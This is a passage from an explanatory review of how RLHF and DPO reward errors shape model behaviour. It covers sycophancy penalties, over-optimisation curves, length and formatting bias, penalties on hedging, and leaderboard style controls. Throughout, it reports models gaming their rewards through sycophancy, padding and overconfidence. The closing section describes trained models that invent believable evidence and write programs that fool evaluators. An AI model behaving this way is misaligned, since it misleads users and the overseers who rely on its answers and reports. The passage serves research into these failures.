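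The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but does not remove any that the starting model already had. It also applies only where the user is wrong, so the developer must know which prompts contain false claims. Computing a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that limits agreement on average.

The hardest part is measuring $A$. An answer can support a false claim through what it leaves out, and a program that detects agreement will make mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Those experiments support penalties of this kind, but not the claim that this particular penalty preserves more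 of the benefits of training than a cruder one would.

### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and tentatively suggests that it can. In other prompts, the user challenged the assistant's earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

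The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, so optimisation should make the policy more truthful on those.

They next split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. Best-of-N always favours the candidates that score well, so the new finding is that a gap measured on one model's instructed answers predicted the direction of change in another model's answers. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, although this is only one pair of models.

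The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their position, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging style. Not every prompt contained a real error. One of three they drew at random to illustrate the scores was a question about the assistant's favourite colour. The reward models were also small by commercial standards, and the theory assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

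### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Gao and colleagues had measured the damage from over-optimisation before anyone derived these formulas for sycophancy. They needed a true reward they could measure cheaply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

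The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Under best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

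Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores began to fall only after more optimisation. More labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

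Random error in the reward cannot explain the fall in quality. If half the variation in scores is independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Wang and colleagues likewise describe "optimization amplification" as pressure toward answers for which the reward extrapolates poorly. The worked example on endorsement shows that amplification can occur without poor extrapolation, because optimisation there only increases the frequency of answers the starting model already wrote.

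These curves also do not show the effect of labellers' biases, because the gold model defines what counts as good. If that model gave higher scores to answers that agree with users, a policy could become more sycophantic while its gold score rose. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture the difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

Many developers combine several rewards, each of which can stop tracking quality at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone, an average of other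 measures of text quality rose to a turning point, which they call a proxy point, and then fell. Because the rewards were correlated, the best combination of the two did not lie at their separate proxy points.

Moskovitz and colleagues therefore treat each proxy point as a target. Their method adjusts the weight on each reward during training so that the reward reaches its target without exceeding it. This improved the evaluation scores, but finding the targets requires measuring true quality repeatedly. That was cheap in their experiment because the measures were automatic, but a developer who needed human ratings would have to pay for each measurement.

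### What later work changed

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With a small β, performance often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the two related methods. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

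Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so length was not the only feature involved. Rafailov and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how accurately a DPO-trained model's implicit reward predicted preference labels and how good its summaries were. This accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

The amount of preference data also limits how much optimisation is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true quality, under the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution across answers:

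$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality, and $q$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit. That term grows slowly, so doubling the number of comparisons adds at most about 0.7 nats to the useful distance.

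Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The square root of $\ln M$ accounted for about 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold score. $\ln M$ without the square root fitted nearly as well, so the experiments are better evidence for strongly diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

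The effect of more optimisation on true quality depends on whether the reward's errors favour the answers that optimisation makes more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an equal error in every score does no harm. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, instead of rising and then falling.

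### Goblins in ChatGPT

In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI (2026) traces an odd verbal habit in its models to a reward. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and other creatures began to appear in its metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else.

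OpenAI then compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher. OpenAI does not say whether this reward came from preference pairs, but the mechanism is the same. Some playful answers happened to contain the words, and training made such answers more common.

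The habit also spread to prompts that never received this reward. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The formula for the best policy does not predict this because it treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Some of that data comes from earlier models' outputs, so a habit can pass from one model to the next.

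OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. Goblins appeared in its output even more often than in GPT-5.4's, although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the references.

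## Verbosity in length and formatting

Length is the best-documented unintended feature in preference training. It is easy to count, so both researchers and reward models could pick up on it easily. Headings, lists, bold text and emoji are nearly as easy to count, and some of them have caused similar problems.

### Early signs in summarisation

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They expected length to affect the comparisons, so they kept only posts whose human-written summary was 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The models still learned to write longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap between their largest model trained on human feedback and a same-sized model trained only to imitate human summaries. Most of the improvement remained after correcting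 for length. Labellers still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before the correction.

OpenAI then tried to stop length from influencing the labels. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), it told labellers to choose the summary that was better for its length. With this instruction, length had no significant effect on the quality ratings. The remedy only works if labellers follow the instruction, so it cannot help with votes from the public, who choose their own standards.

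### How much of the reward gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of RLHF's improvement comes just from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT has human labels on answers to open-ended questions, and Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote the rejected answers under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

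"A Long Way to Go" (Singhal et al., 2023) sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after reinforcement learning. If training had improved something other than length, rewards would have risen within the bins. On WebGPT, increases within bins accounted for only 2% of the total gain.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended on length alone:

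$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when an answer has the target length $L$, which they set between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. It takes no account of what the answer says. A panel of OpenAI models then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
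| Average tokens after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. The judges' own preference for length may explain part of this, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but it cannot explain all of it. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the starting model was longer than the average answer from the length-trained model, yet it won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the length-trained model did better because of the KL penalty. Repetitive padding would move the policy far from the starting model, so writing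 more descriptive answers may reach the target length with a smaller penalty. When they removed the penalty, the win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

So the trained policies may well have improved, but the learned rewards captured little more than length. The preference data alone does not explain this, since the longer answer was chosen in only 56–63% of pairs, yet scores for answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence during training and found that it stayed low on most pairs. Most of the models' confident predictions favored the longer answer, as did most of their confident mistakes. The models came to rely on length because it was easier to learn than anything else in the data.

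Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Raising the KL penalty, penalizing length and excluding long answers from training usually shortened the output, but it was still longer than the starting model's, and several runs failed to learn. Balancing the data, so that the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter, worked well on Stack. Answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing made the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length hardly changed.

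### Reward models, AI labellers and DPO

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same preference in a reward model they trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used it to score 4,000 answers from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and the scores rose strongly with length.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared AI labellers with people. GPT-4 first judged pairs of answers to three creative-writing prompts, and it almost always picked the longer answer when the difference in length was large. The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers next tested GPT-4 on conversations that people had already labelled. GPT-4 usually agreed with the human label when people had preferred the longer answer, but much less often when they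 had preferred the shorter one. On a measure based on the gap between these rates of agreement, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43. The preference also depends on the task. Saito and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher marks for faithfulness and coverage.

DPO also produced overlong answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on the same Anthropic data, in which chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything in it. Smaller values of β, which allow stronger optimisation, produced longer answers, just as stronger optimisation amplified a mild preference in the earlier example of the user's false claim.

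### Lists, bold text and emoji

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in formatting. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 39% of chosen answers contained a list, compared with 32% of rejected ones. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of chosen answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. GPT-4 seemed to favor bold text much more than people did. On AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, bold text appeared in 43% of the answers GPT-4 chose and 17% of those it rejected. But better models may use more formatting, so these figures do not show that the formatting itself won votes.

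To test the effect of format alone, Zhang and colleagues took answers with a given format and removed only the format, making 200 pairs for each format. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 90% of the time, the one with emoji 87% of the time and the one with a list 76% of the time. Four of six open preference models picked bold text more than 95% of the time. One open model picked the version with emoji in 97% of pairs, and another in only 15%. Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to pick the answer with worse content.

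They then measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a dataset of GPT-4 labels and trained a reward model on the rest. It picked the version with a list in 51% of edited pairs, so it was almost neutral. Next, they added a few pairs in which the version with a list always won:

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Picks the version with a list | Picks the version with bold text |
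|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs. This was probably enough because the filtered data had no pairs counting against lists that could offset them. It is therefore easier to shift a model's preference on a rare feature than on a common one. But removing every example of a format does not guarantee neutrality, since the filtered model still mildly preferred bold text.

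After DPO on labels from the biased reward models, a Llama 3 model that already used bold text and lists heavily used them more. Even the reward model trained on filtered data had this effect. Online methods, in which the policy keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, increased the use of these formats more than a single round of DPO did. One round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts led to about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000.

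### Leaderboards and style controls

A developer can also exploit these preferences to climb a public ranking. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares its answers with those of a fixed baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change the result. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

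Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For each model $m$, compared with the baseline $b$, they fit a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\big(\Delta\mathrm{len}/s\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general strength, $\Delta\mathrm{len}$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the typical size of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, which matters more to some models than to others. The tanh function flattens, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Setting the length term to zero and keeping the other terms gives the corrected win rate.

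The correction narrowed the range for the GPT-4 baseline to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with developers having tuned them, deliberately or not, to a judge that scored longer answers higher. Chatbot Arena's voters also prefer longer answers, so the closer agreement shows that the correction brings GPT-4's judgments closer to people's, but not necessarily closer to true quality.

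In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, made a similar correction by adding four style features to the Bradley–Terry regression behind its ranking. The features were length and the numbers of headings, bold elements and lists. The regression estimates a separate coefficient for each feature, so a model's score is adjusted for style. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero, so voters did not show the preference for emoji that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4.

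These controls lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style. In a statement reproduced on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clear that the experimental Llama model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tightened its policies and added the public version of the model to the site. Other leaderboards have adopted similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes corrections for length, formatting and loading time. By October 2026, the leaderboard that Chiang and colleagues introduced showed style-controlled scores by default.

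### Taking length out of the reward

To change what a model learns, developers have to change the reward, not just correct the leaderboard. The simplest change is to subtract a fixed amount for every token. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that this helps, but the right amount is hard to set because the relationship between reward and length shifts as the policy changes.

Their own method gives the reward model two outputs, or heads: $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length. The two heads together have to predict the preference labels, so the usual loss applies to their sum. A second loss pushes them apart:

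$$\big|\rho(r_Q, \mathrm{len})\big| - \rho(r_L, \mathrm{len})$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This loss is lowest when the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head has no correlation with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone. In their experiments, policies trained this way scored better than others of the same length, including those trained with a length penalty.

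Shen and colleagues had used a similar idea with two models. They trained a small model with a high learning rate and added random noise to its input, and it learned crude patterns such as length. They trained a larger model alongside it and used only the larger model to compute the reward.

A correlation captures only a linear relationship, but the relationship between length and reward may be curved. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. They retrained the reward model so its scores would no longer follow this curve, alternating between the two networks. A method they cite, by Huang and colleagues (2025), avoids retraining by estimating the effect of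 length from answers of similar length. A developer can then subtract that estimate from the score.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on two models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the reward model's accuracy fell from 81% to 74% on pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer and rose from 57% to 66% on the others. Overall accuracy barely changed. When they used the reward model to label data for DPO, answers shrank from 254 to 174 tokens on average, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. A plain length penalty and the two-headed method each changed this win rate by at most a point.

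In DPO there is no separate reward to correct, so Park and colleagues put the length penalty into the original objective and derived the loss again. The result has one extra term:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. If the chosen answer is longer, the new term already explains part of the label, so the pair changes the policy less than it would if the chosen answer were shorter. At the same β, the penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate. Park and colleagues could therefore optimise more strongly without getting longer answers. Their models' win rate was higher than that of ordinary DPO models with answers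 of about the same length, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) changed the training data instead. They took 50,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers at different lengths without changing their meaning. In 47% of the pairs, most of these rewrites reversed a reward model's preference. They then trained a reward model on the reversed pairs, along with pairs of equal length in which one answer had worse content. The resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 37%, compared with 19% for one trained on the original reward model, and its answers were little more than half as long.

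The results for the reward models themselves were less impressive. On pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is about chance. On ordinary chat questions from a standard test, it fell from 72% to 49%. Kim and colleagues also found that the two-headed method made the policy worse, with a length-controlled win rate of 12%, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found that it helped slightly. Both groups compared it with their own method, and no neutral comparison has shown which remedy is best.

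Formatting is harder to correct than length because most answers contain none of a given format. When Zhang and colleagues trained a two-headed reward model on bold text, many batches had no bold text, which made the correlation unstable and reduced the model's accuracy. When they skipped the correction for those batches, the model's preference for bold text in edited pairs fell from 89% to about 55%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and produced a less accurate reward model.

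### When length is quality

Several of these remedies aim for a reward uncorrelated with length. Zhao and colleagues question this target because people often prefer thorough answers for good reason, and users sometimes ask for long ones.

Removing the correlation between reward and length can make the reward favour short answers over equally good long ones. Suppose that a complete answer is worth 1 and an incomplete one 0, and that 80% of long answers are complete but only 40% of short ones. Long answers are then worth 0.4 more on average, so removing the correlation means subtracting 0.4 from every long answer. A complete long answer now scores 0.6, while a complete short one scores 1. The corrected reward would also rank a long answer below a short one that was slightly worse.

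Length-controlled rankings have the same weakness, since setting the length term to zero removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding. Edited pairs are a better guide, provided the edit leaves the content unchanged. A length penalty can also have side effects, such as making answers more confident, so shorter output does not prove that a reward has become more accurate.

### Recent models and step-by-step reasoning

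Leaderboard voters still favoured longer answers in 2025, and tests with edited answers have found a length bias in five recent reward models. There is less evidence about whether the leading chat models of late 2026 are still verbose. Style-controlled leaderboards measure what voters like, not whether an answer was longer than necessary.

The problem has also appeared in process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened the steps of mathematical solutions by repeating text or having a language model expand the wording. The reasoning stayed the same, but the longer steps consistently received higher scores. When choosing the best of 16 solutions to problems from MATH500, a standard test, a reward model with no correction for length picked a correct one 44.8% of the time. Combining a length penalty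 with a small model trained to detect wordiness raised this to 49.2% and made the selected solutions 44% shorter. A length penalty alone shortened the solutions by about a tenth and did not change the accuracy.

At least one judge of reasoning errs in the opposite direction. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether individual steps were correct. The share it accepted was about 30 percentage points too low for steps of more than 200 characters, and 7 to 10 points too low for shorter ones. Long steps tend to come late in a solution, where GPT-5-mini was harsher in general, so length may not be the only cause. But a correction that assumes every judge favors length would make this judge less accurate.

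Developers also penalise length in reasoning because long solutions take more compute to generate, but a uniform penalty can discourage useful steps along with padding. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead divides the penalty among steps according to how much each contributes. A step gets credit only if it makes the correct final answer more probable than any earlier step had, so a step that only repeats earlier work gets none.

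## Hallucination and overconfidence

The truth of an answer is harder to judge than its length. Someone who cannot check a claim has to rely on visible signs such as fluency, detail and a confident tone, and a model can produce all of these without having the right answer.

Suppose a user asks when a small-town library opened. One answer gives an exact date and the other is "I don't know." Labellers prefer the date 90% of the time unless they catch it as false, in which case they prefer it only 10% of the time. If the model's dates are right with probability $p$, and labellers catch a false date with probability $c$, the date beats "I don't know" with probability

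$$0.9 - 0.8\,(1-p)\,c$$

Suppose labellers compare an answer that gives a date with one that says "I don't know", and prefer the date unless they notice it is false. If the model's dates are right 20% of the time and labellers catch 30% of the false ones, the date wins 76% of comparisons, although it is usually wrong. Labellers would have to catch more than 62.5% of the false dates before their labels favoured "I don't know". Training on their labels therefore teaches the model to guess, even though none of them likes false dates.

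Studies of hallucination often treat false content, confident wording and failure to abstain as one problem. The statement "The library may have opened in 1931" can be false without being overconfident, and a model that writes "It definitely opened in 1934" may have guessed the right year. Answering "I don't know" avoids a false claim about the library but is unhelpful if the model knows the date. The three problems also need different tests. Researchers have to check facts to find false content, but a program can detect hedges from the wording alone. To tell whether a model should have abstained, researchers need to know how often it answers that question correctly.

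### Assertive wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what overall quality ratings capture. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5, while another marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less. The regression counted only errors that the crowdworkers had noticed.

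In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. They also checked a sample of 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. Judged against these checks, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

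Besides changing the tone, the instructions tended to make cautious answers shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded the refusals and compared both sets of judgements on the same kinds of answer, so a difference in true error rates cannot explain the result. But errors in assertive answers may also have been harder to spot for reasons other than tone.

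Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because better answers sound more assertive. The evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness is weaker. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was not. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

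### The penalty for hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score short replies to questions about capital cities, with and without phrases such as "I'm certain it's" and "I think it's". Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a labeller would prefer the plain one.

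The labels used to train that reward model showed a much milder preference. Across the four training datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Labellers seemed to dislike hedging without favouring emphatic certainty. A separate analysis of one of the datasets, HH-RLHF, also found that labellers disliked expressed uncertainty. These figures do not control for content, so some hedged answers may have been rejected because they were less accurate or less useful.

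Zhou and colleagues also compared models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of training. Models without RLHF used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF models did the reverse. The Llama 2 chat models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF may not explain the whole change in that family. When the researchers asked nine models from 2023 to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

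Rewarding plain statements over hedged ones can mislead readers even if nobody rewards emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatically certain ones. When the reply opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Readers therefore took an answer without a hedge to be certain.

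Early overconfidence also had lasting effects. In a separate game of 50 rounds, participants learned after each choice whether it was right. Some saw five emphatic but wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. They then made the right choice in 86% of the later rounds, in which the AI's wording matched its accuracy. Participants who had seen five correct but needlessly hedged answers made the right choice in 98% of those later rounds.

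### Confidence scores in reward models

A hedge can change the meaning of an answer, so Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested confidence separately by adding a confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Between two copies of the same answer, reward models consistently favoured the one with a score of 7–10 over the one with a score of 0–3, for both chosen and rejected answers. Because the content was identical, this is stronger evidence of a preference for confidence than the comparisons of different answers. More recent reward models also favour overconfident wording in tests with edited answers.

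This bias could teach a policy to claim high confidence whether or not its answer is right. On a set of common-sense questions, models trained with RLHF or DPO mostly gave high confidence scores, while the same models before that training gave a wider range. Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

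Their results for Llama 3 mostly contradict their conclusion that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse. Its calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons, while most of the changes for Mistral were small increases. When Llama 3 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RLHF raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced its calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26. If its confidence always exceeded its accuracy, adding its accuracy and calibration error gives an average stated confidence of about 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% afterwards, so its calibration improved only because it got more answers right.

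Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One fine-tunes the reward model on edited pairs, so that it favours high confidence in chosen answers and low confidence in rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the answer's score without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. With a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer gains 0.8 for scoring one point above average and loses 0.8 for scoring one point below. Both remedies reduced calibration error in most tests and kept accuracy about the same. Neither uses fact-checked labels, so both tie the policy's confidence to labellers' preferences or the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives a convincing falsehood a high score, the second remedy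 rewards the policy for stating it with high confidence.

### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to test it and decide whether it was correct.

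The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| | Arguments, task-specific reward | Arguments, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
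|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. After training, the question-answering models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read but often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

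The results may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because the training setup withheld information that the models needed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages severely during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened examples did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models did not see the passages. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model lacked the information to check the answer, so sounding persuasive was the main way left to earn a higher reward.

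Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passages explains most of the improvement.

The new experiment leaves part of the original claim untested because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. The improved model's remaining errors could still have become more convincing. They also did not retrain the models for the other two experiments. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

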